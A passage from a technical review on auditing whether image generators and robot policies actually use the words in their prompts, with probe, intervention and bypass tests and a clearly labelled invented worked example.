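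Mazur and colleagues conclude that the text stream represents the negation correctly but the information doesn't reach the image stream. The generator can draw a room with no cat, which rules out a skill fault. T5 must also have passed on some trace of "without", because nothing else could have activated the feature. But that trace is limited evidence, because a feature for "without" need not record what the room is without. The correct representation of "no cat" might also lie in features the researchers didn't find, and they tried only one strength. A use fault is the most likely explanation, but a probe on T5's token states should first test whether they distinguish "a room with a dog and without a cat" from the reverse.

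The same method worked much better for left and right, which makes a general failure of the method less likely. The prompts described a red object on the left. Strengthening the text feature for "right" and suppressing the one for "left" moved the red object to the right half of the picture in 85% of generations. So the text features for position do affect the layout in this generator.

Tracing can also reveal what counteracts a word in the prompt. For "a white stop sign", the features for "white" reduced the activity of a red feature in the image stream, but features associated with stop signs increased it by more. Across eight prompts with unusual colours, the generator used the requested colour 36% of the time. Suppressing the red feature and three of its associated text features raised this to 82%, but also destroyed the object in 14% of the pictures.

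These tests need the intervention to come early in the generation process. The text stream supplied 89.9% of the influence on the studied image features at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the cat features removed the cat from 72% of pictures when done in the first two steps, but from none when done in the last two.

### Missing or misaligned information

Hemmat and colleagues make the general argument that the information is misaligned rather than missing, since generators kept confusing attributes and positions after their designers added T5. In their view, the text encoder preserves the prompt's structure in a form shaped by language, but ordinary training never rewards the generator for connecting that structure with the structure of pictures.

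To test this, they left the encoders alone and added a second training objective. It pushes the generator's internal states towards those of a separate vision encoder, and the difference between the T5 and CLIP embeddings determines which part of the states has to match. With a model of 458 million parameters, the share of correct pictures rose in every category of a standard test:

| Task | Ordinary training | With the added objective |
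|---|---|---|
| One object | 51.6% | 63.4% |
| Two objects | 3.8% | 6.1% |
| Counting | 11.6% | 15.9% |
| Position | 2.5% | 7.3% |
| Colours of two objects | 2.3% | 6.8% |

The encoders were the same in both columns, so they did not cause the failures that disappeared. But more than 90% of the pictures testing position and the colours of two objects were still wrong, and the experiment doesn't show why. The models were small and trained from scratch, and they failed to draw even a single object more than a third of the time. The comparison of different text signals also measured image quality, so it isn't evidence that the T5–CLIP difference improves binding in particular.

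Other evidence suggests that the encoder does matter when CLIP is the only one. *CCG Diffusion* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) applied the same repairs to Stable Diffusion 1.4, which uses CLIP, and to Sana, which uses Gemma 2. One repair adds placement instructions to the prompt. Two others guide attention while the picture forms, for example by drawing "blue" and "banana" to the same region. The table shows how much removing each repair lowered the score for colour binding, on a scale from 0 to 1.

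| Repair removed | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Sana |
|---|---|---|
| Placement instructions in the prompt | 0.021 | 0.065 |
| Stronger attention guidance for selected words | 0.032 | 0.012 |
| Guidance towards separate regions | 0.030 | 0.006 |

The difference was larger for ambiguous sentences such as "the boy looks at the girl with a telescope". Rewording them to allow only one meaning raised the score by 18 points on Sana and by about 4 on Stable Diffusion, where the effect was not statistically significant.

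Yamaki and colleagues suggest that Gemma can represent the reworded sentence and CLIP largely can't, so a CLIP-based generator needs guidance that doesn't pass through the text. This is plausible, but the two generators also differ in design and training, and the contrast was much weaker for texture. Guidance on the direction of spatial relations helped both generators a great deal, which suggests that a generator has trouble placing objects even with a good language-model encoder.

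An older comparison suggests the same thing. In *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025), people judged pictures from five generators. SDXL, the only one without T5, put colours on the right objects 40% of the time, while the other four did so 93% to 97% of the time. The gap was similar for shapes, with 3% for SDXL and 30% to 60% for the others. There was no such gap for negation, where SDXL scored 46%, as high as any of the others, or for counting, where all five scored 0%.

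The missing-information explanation for binding errors fits CLIP-only generators fairly well and newer ones less well. Stronger encoders have not been enough to fix errors in negation and counting.

### Counting: a number the generator receives but doesn't follow

Leading image generators still make counting errors. In 2026, Abdoli and colleagues gave 48 difficult prompts to four commercial generators. The two best, Gemini 3 Pro Image and FLUX.2, lost points mainly for wrong counts and distorted shapes.

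*NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) measured how performance falls as the number of objects requested rises from 1 to 100. The score is 1 minus the relative error, so drawing 15 objects instead of 20 gets 0.75. FLUX.2-dev averaged 0.56 for requests up to 25, 0.37 for 26 to 50 and 0.08 for 76 to 100. None of the five commercial systems reached 0.75 even in the lowest range, although some of their pictures date from early 2025.

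They propose a mechanism that would be a skill fault. Suppose a picture has room for *M* separate objects and the generator places *n* objects at random. Two that land in the same place merge, and the expected number of visible objects is

$$M\left[1-\left(1-\frac1M\right)^{n}\right]$$

With room for 100 objects, a request for 10 loses about 0.4 on average and a request for 30 loses about 4. Prompts that asked for a grid did score higher (0.45) than prompts that asked for a scene (0.31) or a random arrangement (0.32), but the paper notes that objects in a grid may also be larger or easier for the software to detect.

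Merging can't be the whole explanation, because the formula predicts that a larger request always yields more visible objects on average. *Same Layout, Different Count* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports two generators that don't fit this prediction. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium typically drew between 4.5 and 8.5 objects for any request above ten. FLUX.1-dev drew fewer objects as the request grew, and only one or two when thirty were requested.

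Their study, from November 2026, comes closest to separating a number lost in the encoder from one the generator cannot draw. With the same starting noise and the same prompt, a generator produces the same picture. Yue and Vance kept the object and the noise fixed and changed only the number. People who didn't know the request counted the objects in 3,088 pictures. With $n(c)$ for the count when the prompt asks for *c*, the main measure is

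$$\text{order}=\Pr\big[n(c')>n(c)\;\big|\;n(c')\ne n(c)\big],\qquad c'>c$$

The score is 100% if the larger request always produces more objects and 50% if the number has no consistent effect. A simulated generator that follows the requested number only approximately scores 72% to 80% for requests of 12 to 25, even though it draws the exact number just 5% to 7% of the time.

| Generator | Text encoder | Order, 2–8 | Order, 12–25 | Exactly right, 12–30 |
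|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | T5 and CLIP | 90% | 47% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | CLIP and T5 | 80% | 57% | 4% |
| SDXL | CLIP | 89% | 65% | 3% |
| FLUX.2 klein | Qwen3 | 89% | 73% | 13% |
| Qwen-Image | Qwen2.5-VL | 99% | 78% | 21% |

All five generators follow requests for small numbers of objects. Above ten, only the two that use language-model encoders without CLIP do as well as the loose estimator. SDXL, which uses only CLIP, did at least as well as the two generators that use both CLIP and T5, so the encoder may not explain the difference. The results come from 16 kinds of object, and the margins of error are wide.

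Yue and Vance then looked for the fault in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Its pooled CLIP vector still contained the large numbers in roughly the right order. When they put different numbers into the CLIP and T5 inputs, the generator responded to small numbers from either encoder but not to large ones. Words for large numbers changed the picture in the first steps, when words for small numbers also take effect, but only 46% of the changes in count went in the right direction.

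The generator can draw large numbers of objects, though. The researchers tiled a picture of the object into a grid with the requested number of copies, added heavy noise, and let the unchanged generator finish from there. It produced exactly the right number in 59% of pictures, compared with 4% from the prompt alone. Describing the grid in words hardly helped. The grid may have supplied the layout for the generator, but a version fine-tuned on pictures with randomly assigned numbers drew 33 to 36 objects without any grid, for every request from 12 to 25. It lacked a link between the requested number and how many objects it drew.

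The main problem past ten is therefore a use fault. Poor drawing may also contribute, but it explains at most roughly the 41% of pictures that were wrong even with a grid. The encoder may also not clearly distinguish 24 from 25, since recovering the order of the numbers is easier than recovering their exact values.

Blurring may begin much earlier. When Mazur and colleagues examined FLUX.1 schnell, "three apples" mainly activated a text feature for three, but "five apples" activated features for every number from two to eight. For prompts that asked for five objects, strengthening a number's features gave these average counts:

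| Strengthened number | Average count |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

The order is right, but strengthening the "five" feature moved the count away from five. These features belong to the generator's own text stream, so the imprecision could come from T5 or from the generator's first layers. Probing T5's output for exact numbers would show which.

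The starting noise also matters. *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that generators base the layout on the noise rather than the requested count. Yue and Vance confirmed this in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but found that the noise doesn't fix the number of objects. For counts above ten, changing the requested number changed how many objects appeared about as much as changing the noise did, and so did writing "12" instead of "twelve".

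An auditor who can fix the starting noise can run the same test without access to the generator's internals. Yue and Vance recommend testing a few dozen kinds of object, requesting four or five widely spaced numbers of each from the same noise. They recommend that people count the objects, because detection software misses some in dense crowds. The auditor should also run each prompt with new noise and with an irrelevant change, such as "photograph" for "photo". If changing the requested number affects the count no more than these changes do, and in no consistent direction, the generator isn't following the number. The next steps are to probe the encoder's output for the number and, where the software allows it, to start the generator from a noisy grid.

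## Finding out whether a robot obeys the words it receives

An image generator starts from a prompt and some noise, so a picture that matches the prompt usually depends at least partly on the words. A robot also has a camera, and a familiar scene may be enough to reveal the task. Its success is therefore weaker evidence that it followed the instruction.

### How training makes the words unnecessary

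Vision-language-action policies, which build on a model pretrained on images and text, learn to act by imitating demonstrations. Each demonstration has one instruction from start to finish.

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, use information theory to explain why such a policy can learn to do without the instruction. Let *V* be the scene, *L* the instruction and *A* the action. The *conditional mutual information* $I(A;L\mid V)$ is how much the instruction reveals about the action to someone who can already see the scene. It has an upper limit:

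$$I(A;L\mid V)=H(L\mid V)-H(L\mid A,V)\le H(L\mid V)$$

Here $H(L\mid V)$ is how uncertain the instruction remains once the scene is known.

Suppose a dataset has ten equally common scenes, each with its own task. Without the picture, the instruction supplies $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3 bits, of information about what to do. With the picture it supplies none. If a scene comes with two tasks, the limit depends on how evenly the demonstrations are divided:

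| Share of demonstrations with the usual task | Most the instruction can add |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits |
| 98% | 0.14 bits |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit |

If a policy is trained to give the demonstrated actions a high probability, this is also the most that reading the instruction can lower its average loss.

When the value is zero, a policy that follows the instruction fits the data exactly as well as one that ignores it, so whether the policy learns to rely on language depends on pretraining and other details of the method. Lian and colleagues go too far in saying that a value of zero prevents such learning. The limit can fail when the policy sees only an encoded version of the picture, although *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) claims that it holds. The ten scenes are a counterexample, because if the image encoder discarded whatever distinguishes them, the instruction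 would again add 3.3 bits of information.

Lian and colleagues trained a policy with the instructions hidden to see how well it could perform without language. They tested it on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each.

| Suite | Success with instructions | Success without |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
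| LIBERO-Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, so a policy without language can succeed at most one time in ten. In the other suites, the scene nearly always reveals the task. A policy that has never received an instruction therefore averages 71% across the benchmark.

### Naming a different object in the same scene

A better test changes the instruction while keeping the scene the same. The auditor chooses a scene the policy handles well, names another object that is visible and within reach, and records which object the arm moves toward. The auditor also keeps the starting positions and random seeds the same, so any change in behaviour comes from the instruction.

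In October 2026, Jiang and colleagues ran this test on the vision-language-action policies π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. They also tested FastWAM and LingBot-VA, two *world-action models*, which learn to predict future video as well as actions. Each simulated scene came from LIBERO-Object and held six objects and a basket. The instruction "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" might become "pick up the milk and place it in the basket". The researchers also built six real scenes with six objects each. The table shows how often the arm committed to each object and how often it completed the task with that object.

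| Setting | Policy | Went for requested object | Completed | Went for old object | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

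With their original instructions, all four policies succeed on at least 98% of LIBERO-Object trials.

With a skill fault, the arm would normally head for the milk and fail to grasp it. Here the arm hardly ever headed for the milk, and when π0.5 did so in simulation, it usually finished the task. The training data also included every object. Still, a policy might be able to reach the milk only where it stood in the demonstrations.

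*BEHAVIOR-Spatial Benchmark* (2026) shows how to measure that part of the problem. When the researchers changed the requested object in familiar layouts, the policy scored 16.1% on a lenient measure of success. With a dot marking the correct object, it scored 38.0%. The gain shows that the policy sometimes failed because it did not identify the requested object. The remaining failures have other causes, which may include a lack of skill.

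LIBERO-Goal gives almost the opposite result. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave two trained versions of GR00T N1.7 the instruction for a different task in the shared scene. The models completed the new task in 92.0% and 96.0% of 200 episodes. From the same starting positions with no instruction, they completed it in 3.0% and 5.0%, so the words made the difference. An auditor should always measure the success rate without an instruction, because a robot may choose the requested object by default.

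*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports that the policy OpenVLA-OFT obeyed a changed instruction 97% of the time where only the words identified the task, and 0% where the layout also identified it. For π0.5, the figures were 97% and 28%. The contrast strongly suggests that the training scenes determine whether a policy uses the words, though the π0.5 result shows that redundant words can still have some influence.

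### Which parts of the instruction have an effect

Swapping one object for another tests only whether the robot obeys the object's name. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) changed four parts of the instruction for π0.5, with 20 attempts per task. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks.

| What changed | Example of the new request | Tasks | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | pick up the ramekin, not the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
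| Destination | place it on the stove, not the plate | 13 | 0% |
| Spatial description | the bowl to the right of the plate, not of the ramekin | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | open the drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

Hou and Zhao conclude that the policy ignores the destination more than any other part of a request. They checked in the simulator that each request was physically possible, but their score counts only completed tasks, so a robot that turned towards the stove and then dropped the bowl would also score zero. The rows for spatial descriptions and actions cover very few tasks, and success after a change of object ranged from 0% to 80% depending on the task. An auditor therefore needs to test many objects and layouts, and to record where the arm went as well as whether the robot completed the task.

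None of these changes tests a prohibition. *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (2026) separates the part of an instruction that names the task from the part that describes how to do it. "Do not touch the knife" belongs to the second part. Testing it requires the three versions of the knife request described earlier.

### Why sensitivity to language is not obedience

A robot's failure on garbled instructions doesn't show that it normally follows clear ones, because unfamiliar text can disrupt a policy's movements even if familiar text doesn't determine its target. Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with random sentences built from templates, such as "Find the rusty lamp and bring it to the volcano". On LIBERO-Object, π0.5's success at the original task fell from 98.2% to 64.9%, and GR00T's from 98.5% to 52.8%. Yet these policies almost always went for the original task's object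 when the instruction clearly named another.

Replacing only the nouns had little effect on LIBERO-Object, where π0.5 still succeeded 96.6% of the time. This adds little evidence that the policy ignores object names, because the test seems to have left many of them in place. The paper's list of replaceable words includes "basket" but not "ketchup", "milk", "soup", "juice" or "dressing". By that list, the names of five of the ten target objects stayed in the instructions.

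Translation is a more natural way to show the same gap between sensitivity and obedience. In *When Does Language Matter?* (ACL 2026), Dong, Han and colleagues translated LIBERO's instructions from English into nine other languages. Average success fell by roughly 30 to 46 percentage points, but results differed greatly between suites.

| Policy and suite | English | Range over nine languages |
|---|---|---|
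| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Object | 98.4% | 73.2–97.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Goal | 97.9% | 6.4–15.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Object | 98.8% | 67.8–80.8% |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Goal | 97.6% | 11.4–16.8% |

With French instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.6% of the time on LIBERO-Object but only 15.2% of the time on LIBERO-Goal, not far above the 10% that a policy could get there without any instruction. Someone who tested only LIBERO-Object might conclude that the robot understands French.

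Dong and colleagues also examined 100 failures and found that 53 first went wrong as the robot moved towards its target. This supports recording the first object or place the arm approaches, because by the end of a trial a wrong choice of target can look the same as a failed grasp.

Scores from impossible requests can also be misleading. *Restoring Linguistic Grounding in VLA Models via Train-Free Attention Recalibration* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests robots with requests such as picking out a white bowl when the only bowl is black. Its grounding score is the success rate with the normal instruction minus the rate at which the robot still completes the original task when given the impossible one. A low score warns that the robot may be ignoring the words, but a high score could mean either that it understood the contradiction or that the unusual wording disrupted its behavior.

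### What robots do when nobody gives an instruction

A robot with no instruction should stay still. Jang and colleagues gave six trained policies an empty instruction in LIBERO-Goal, with 200 episodes each. They counted an episode as "not started" only if the arm moved less than 5 cm, touched nothing and completed nothing. By that measure, no policy stayed still in any episode.

Five of the six policies completed a task that nobody had requested, at rates from 30.5% of episodes (Fast-WAM) to 94.0% (π0.5). The sixth, SmolVLA, did so in only 2.5%, but it touched the stove first in 198 of 200 episodes. The tasks completed most often differed between policies. For example, π0.5 most often put the bowl on the plate.

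The standard score misses most of this behaviour because it counts only the scene's original task. Without an instruction, one version of GR00T completed that task in 6.5% of episodes, but it completed some task in 63.0% of the same episodes.

This probably happens because the demonstrations contain no examples of holding still on purpose. Jang and colleagues note that each demonstration starts with a task and ends when the task is complete, and that some builders also delete moments when the robot is still. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes the same gap for instructions that don't fit the scene, where the policy keeps handling whatever objects are there.

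Refusing to run the robot on an empty instruction therefore solves only part of the problem. The two GR00T versions also moved every time someone asked for something impossible, such as "eat the cream cheese" or "paint the cabinet red", and completed some other task in 61.0% and 73.0% of those episodes.

Telling the robot to stay still didn't help either. Jang and colleagues put "if no task is given do not move" before empty and meaningless instructions. Although the policies had learned to use words to choose between tasks, all six still moved every time, and three completed more unrequested tasks than they had without the added sentence. This suggests that other prohibitions may fail too, although this was only one wording.

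### Whether a readable word is a usable word

Jiang and colleagues trained linear probes to test whether the policies π0.5 and GR00T retain the name of the new object. The probes recovered the requested object almost perfectly from the instruction tokens' states, both before and after fine-tuning on robot data. The researchers conclude that the policies encode the new target, but that this encoding doesn't control the action.

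This result rules out the complete loss of the object's name, but the test is easy to pass because the lexical baseline would be just as high. The probes also had only 60 simulated and 36 real combinations of scene and target for training and testing. The result doesn't show whether the policies retain the difference between "left" and "right" or which of two objects should go on the other.

Even if a probe can read an object's name, such as milk, the policy may not have been able to use it, because it also has to find the milk in the picture. A more useful probe would try to recover the requested object's position from the numbers that the action module receives, in layouts the probe hasn't seen. Jiang and colleagues show one example where the policy may have failed to find the requested object. When the request changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, attention from the words for the new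 target stayed on the tomato sauce, which the robot then picked up.

They also estimated how much the instruction's tokens contribute to the action by adding up what each token passes on through attention. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on another simulated benchmark and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T, it was about 12% to 23.4%. The main visual or joint inputs had larger shares, but choosing between ten tasks takes only 3.3 bits, so even a small contribution from the instruction could be enough. If the LIBERO range includes LIBERO-Goal, where π0.5 obeys changed instructions, a share of about a quarter can't explain why it disobeys them in LIBERO-Object.

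Fine-tuning also changed how π0.5 organises these states. In the middle layers, they clustered by requested object before fine-tuning and by scene afterwards. This fits with a policy that has learned to rely on the scene, but Jiang and colleagues do not call any of these patterns the cause.

To establish a cause, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and watch what the robot does. Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, recorded the activity in π0.5's vision-language part during a run with the correct instruction, then copied it into a run with no instruction. Success on LIBERO-Goal rose from 6.0% to 80.0%, so this activity can determine which task the robot performs. But they copied the activity for the picture as well as the words, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the instruction.

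Their most striking result is less informative on this point. When they copied activity from one task into another at two layers of the action module, π0.5 followed the first task's path 99.6% of the time. Those appear to be the last two of 18 layers, where the computed movement is nearly complete, so one would expect the robot to follow that path.

An auditor could run a narrower version of this test by copying only the states at the word "milk" into a run that asks for ketchup. If the arm turns towards the milk, the word's states can control the choice of target. If it doesn't, the auditor can repeat the test at other layers. *VLA-Trace* (2026) distinguishes blocking attention to the instruction, which tests whether that path is necessary, from copying states, which tests whether they are enough to produce the behaviour.

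### Policies that pass the test

The best evidence that a policy could have used the words is that the same model uses them after different training. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on scenes with several suitable objects, where only the instruction identified the right one. In 100 new scenes with six objects each, the policy reached the requested object 74% of the time. When they named a different object in the same scene, it reached the new object 72% of the time, compared with about 17% for choosing at random. So π0.5's architecture and pretraining don't prevent it from obeying changed object names.

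The robot still reached for something in every trial with an empty instruction, so choosing the right object and holding still when it should not act are separate abilities.

Zhao and colleagues also tested other kinds of words. The table shows how often each policy reached the right object, alongside the approximate rate for picking a candidate at random.

| What identifies the object | Candidates | Random choice | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
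|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its category | 6 | 17% | 82% | 76% |
| An attribute such as colour or size | 3 | 33% | 81% | 76% |
| Its position relative to another object | 2 | 50% | 46% | 50% |

For positions such as "left of" and "behind", neither policy did better than choosing at random between the two similar objects. The position tests used a different robot arm, but that can't easily explain a score at the level of guessing. The failure could be an encoding fault or a use fault, and probes for object names can't distinguish between the two.

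Training on scenes that require language also helped a real robot. With 200 real demonstrations, π0.5 reached the requested object among similar-looking alternatives in 19 of 50 trials. Adding 2,000 simulated demonstrations raised this to 34 of 50.

Adding a few such examples to ordinary data may not be enough. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success on one changed request from 3.75% to 90% by training on that task alone. When they trained on five changed tasks and one original, success on the changed tasks was 28%. When they included all 40 original tasks, it fell to 4%, probably in part because the words made a difference in only a small part of the larger mixture.

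A policy can also pass the test by memorising one movement for each instruction. LIBERO-Goal has only ten instructions in one layout, so ten stored movements could be enough. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) warns that a policy may respond to both the words and the scene and still fail to combine them. To check for this, the auditor should also keep the instruction fixed and swap the positions of two objects. If the instruction is "pick up the milk", a robot that obeys it should reach for the milk in its new position, while one that has memorised a movement will reach for the object that took the milk's place.

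## Combining the tests into a verdict

A probe can show that "left" is still in the embedding, and a swapped command can show that the robot doesn't act on it. Neither test shows whether the arm could put the cup on the left if the request reached it perfectly. For that, the auditor needs a third test that bypasses the encoder. The three results usually point to one fault, but some combinations fit several.

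### Leaving the encoder out

In a *bypass test*, the auditor marks the distinction by hand and gives the mark directly to the reader. For left and right, the mark can be an extra input of +1 when the cup belongs on the left and −1 when it belongs on the right. If the system succeeds with the mark, it has the skill.

Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, applied the same idea to a system that wrote captions for photographs. One component listed words for what was in the picture, another wrote candidate captions from the list, and a third chose the best caption. People corrected one component's output at a time while the rest ran as before. Correcting the word list improved the system by 18%, correcting the candidates by 3%, and correcting the final choice by 27%. The designers had expected the word list to matter more than the final choice.

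A robot policy has never received the hand-made signal, so the auditor usually has to retrain it. As when testing a replacement encoder, the auditor should train two copies for the same length of time on the same demonstrations, but give one the true signal and the other +1 or −1 at random. The demonstrations should show both outcomes from the same starting scenes, or the policy may learn to ignore the signal, just as it can learn to ignore words.

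When a bypass fails, the arm may still be capable of the task. In *BC-Z*, Jang, Irpan and colleagues (2022) trained separate robot policies for four tasks, with more than 300 demonstrations and some human corrections. A single-task policy needs no instruction, so the encoder can't be to blame if it fails. All four policies failed every time, although people had demonstrated the tasks by steering the robot. The arm could therefore do the tasks, but the policies hadn't learned them. An auditor can make the same check by having a person steer the arm through the failed task.

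Rewording the request takes less work than retraining. If a robot fails at "not the knife", the auditor can ask for "the fork" instead. The new words still go through the encoder, so the rewording tests only whether the robot can do what the original request required.

For an image generator, the auditor can search for a better embedding. In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) kept the generator of Stable Diffusion 1.4 frozen. They started from CLIP's embedding of a prompt such as "a red book and a yellow table" and adjusted it to fit good pictures of that prompt. The average score for binding attributes to objects rose from 0.36 to 0.75 for colour, from 0.43 to 0.73 for texture and from 0.36 to 0.59 for shape.

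Zarei and colleagues conclude that CLIP's output is a main cause of binding errors. Their result shows that the generator could draw many of the scenes, but not that CLIP had lost the information. They also trained a linear map on CLIP's token states, which also raised the scores, though by less. The map receives nothing about the prompt except CLIP's numbers, so any binding it restored must already have been in them. That part of the problem was a use fault, which fits the view of Hemmat and colleagues that the information is present but misaligned.

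### Reading the three results together

The probe has to test the numbers the reader receives, and the behaviour test should use fixed scenes. In the table below, a probe passes if it clearly beats the lexical baseline and reaches, say, 90%. The behaviour test passes if the success rate is high enough for the job. No study has established these cut-offs, so the auditor should choose them before running the tests.

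| Probe | Behaviour | With hand-made signal | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Passes | Encoding fault, if the probe can find a planted signal of the same size |
| Passes | Fails | Passes | Use fault, or readout fault if the reader is a fixed formula |
| Passes | Fails | Fails | Skill fault, which may hide a use fault |
| Fails | Fails | Fails | Skill fault, perhaps with an encoding fault as well |
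| Fails | Passes | Not needed | Ambiguous: the probe may be too weak, or the scene may reveal the answer |
| Passes | Passes | Not needed | No fault found for this distinction |

If the reader is a fixed formula, as in image search, the search for an ideal query vector replaces the bypass test.

Researchers have often found that probes do well on a task where the model does badly. Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024), in *Vision language models are blind*, tested two small models on whether two circles overlap and how often two lines cross. Linear probes on the image encoders' features were right at least 99.47% of the time. The models were right 73% and 84% of the time on circles (guessing gives 50%), and 33% and 38% on lines (guessing gives 33%). The researchers ran no bypass test, but a language model can surely produce the word "two", so a use fault is the natural explanation.

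The robot policies that Jiang and colleagues tested show the same combination. The researchers also computed the action that each layer of the action module would produce, and these predictions changed when the instruction named a different object. So the words affected the action somewhat, but usually not enough to change which object the robot chose.

A probe can also succeed by detecting the wrong fact. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred the part of a picture that a question was about. On 83 examples, probes told blurred pictures from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, while six models changed their answers on only 2% to 11%. The same models changed their answers more often on a control group of other examples, which makes the result more convincing. But Zhang chose the 83 examples because one of the models hardly reacted to them, so that model's low rate is partly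 due to the selection. More importantly, an encoder can encode blur without encoding the answer, so an auditor's probe should recover the same fact that is supposed to change the behaviour.

### When the results fit more than one fault

If the probe fails but the robot succeeds, the reader may be combining information that the probe never received together. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied how models identify parts of animals, such as a cat's ear. When they stopped CLIP's image encoder from passing information between the patches showing the part and the rest of the picture, the language model largely made up for it by combining the patches itself. When they blocked this exchange in both the encoder and the language model, identification got much worse. A probe that receives one patch or token at a time could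 therefore miss a distinction that the reader can recover, so it should get everything the reader gets. If the probe still fails, the auditor should check whether the scene reveals the answer.

An encoding fault can hide a use fault. Suppose the encoder drops "left" and the policy has also learned to act on the scene alone. Retraining with a hand-made signal on balanced scenes fixes both, so the auditor sees only the encoding fault. Nushi and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which correcting either of two components alone does nothing, but correcting both helps a great deal. The auditor therefore has to repeat the behaviour test after repairing the encoder.

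A bypass also rules out faults only in the stages before the point where the signal enters. In *WatchAct* (2026), a robot has to work out its task by watching a person. When researchers gave the policy π0.5 a correct written plan, it still struggled with long tasks, picked up the wrong objects and put things in the wrong places. The plan ruled out mistakes in understanding the person, but the policy still had to follow written instructions.

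Correcting one component can make the result worse. In one of Nushi and colleagues' examples, the word list for a picture of a teddy bear wrongly included "computer". Correcting the list made the caption worse, because the captioning component gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and produced a caption about a person instead. If the result gets worse after a bypass, the later component may have adapted to the earlier one's mistakes.

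Smooth movement towards the wrong object doesn't fully test a robot's skill either. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) changed the fruit named in the instruction, and the robot still reached for the original fruit in all 10 episodes. The paper attributes this to the policy failing to use the instruction rather than being unable to act. This is probably right, but reaching one fruit doesn't show that the robot can reach another. When the instruction stayed the same but two fruits swapped positions, the robot grasped the right one in only 3 of 18 episodes. A signal marking the requested fruit would show how much of the failure comes from a lack of skill.

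### A worked audit of an invented robot arm

The robot arm in this example and its results are made up. The arm's policy receives one pooled vector from a frozen text encoder. Each percentage comes from 200 trials.

| Distinction | Guessing | Probe on pooled vector | Behaviour | Bypass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 50% | 55% | 52% | 95% | Encoding fault at pooling |
| Negation | 50% | 96% | 5% | 94% | Use fault |
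| Counting | 25% | 93% | 40% | 42% | Skill fault |

**Left and right.** The requests use both "left" and "right", with the cup and the plate in either order. "The cup left of the plate" and "the plate right of the cup" ask for the same arrangement, so you can't tell from a list of the words which object goes on the left. With 200 trials, the probe's 55% accuracy can't be distinguished from guessing. The same probe easily detects a planted signal of the appropriate size.

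The auditor then trains a probe on all the token states, and the probe scores 97%. The encoder did represent the arrangement, but pooling lost it. The policy can't use the information in the token states because it never receives them. With a hand-made signal, the policy puts the correct object on the left 95% of the time. A copy trained with a random signal stays near 50%, so extra training can't explain the improvement.

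In the negation test, a knife and a fork lie on the table, and the command is "hand me the one that is not the knife" or "hand me the one that is not the fork". The probe has to name the item the person wants. The test also includes commands without "not", so the probe can't succeed by recognising the noun alone.

The robot succeeds in 5% of trials, compared with the 50% it would get by guessing. It always hands over one of the two items, so it gives the person the forbidden one in 190 of 200 trials. The robot succeeds 94% of the time when the auditor asks for "the fork" or "the knife" directly, so it has the skill. The probe shows that the pooled vector identifies the right item, but the policy responds to the noun and ignores the "not".

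In the counting task, the person asks for two to five cups. The number can be read correctly from the pooled vector 93% of the time, but the robot brings the right number in only 40% of trials. After the policy is retrained with a separate input for each number, the robot succeeds in 42%. The margin of error on this 2-point difference is about 10 points, so the separate inputs may have helped a little, but they can't have helped much.

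The auditor should watch how the robot fails. If it drops cups, it needs better handling. If it loses track of how many it has delivered, it needs some form of memory. There may also be a use fault, because if the robot can't deliver three cups, the auditor can't see whether it would have stopped at three. Asking it to tap the table three times would test this with an easier movement.

The behaviour and bypass columns take 1,200 robot trials, or 40 hours at two minutes each.

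### Dividing errors when the probe is imperfect

Real results are often mixed. Suppose the auditor examines each failed trial and the probe detects the right answer in the embedding in 70% of them. The true share of use faults may be higher or lower than 70%, because a probe can miss information that is there and can give the right answer by chance when it isn't.

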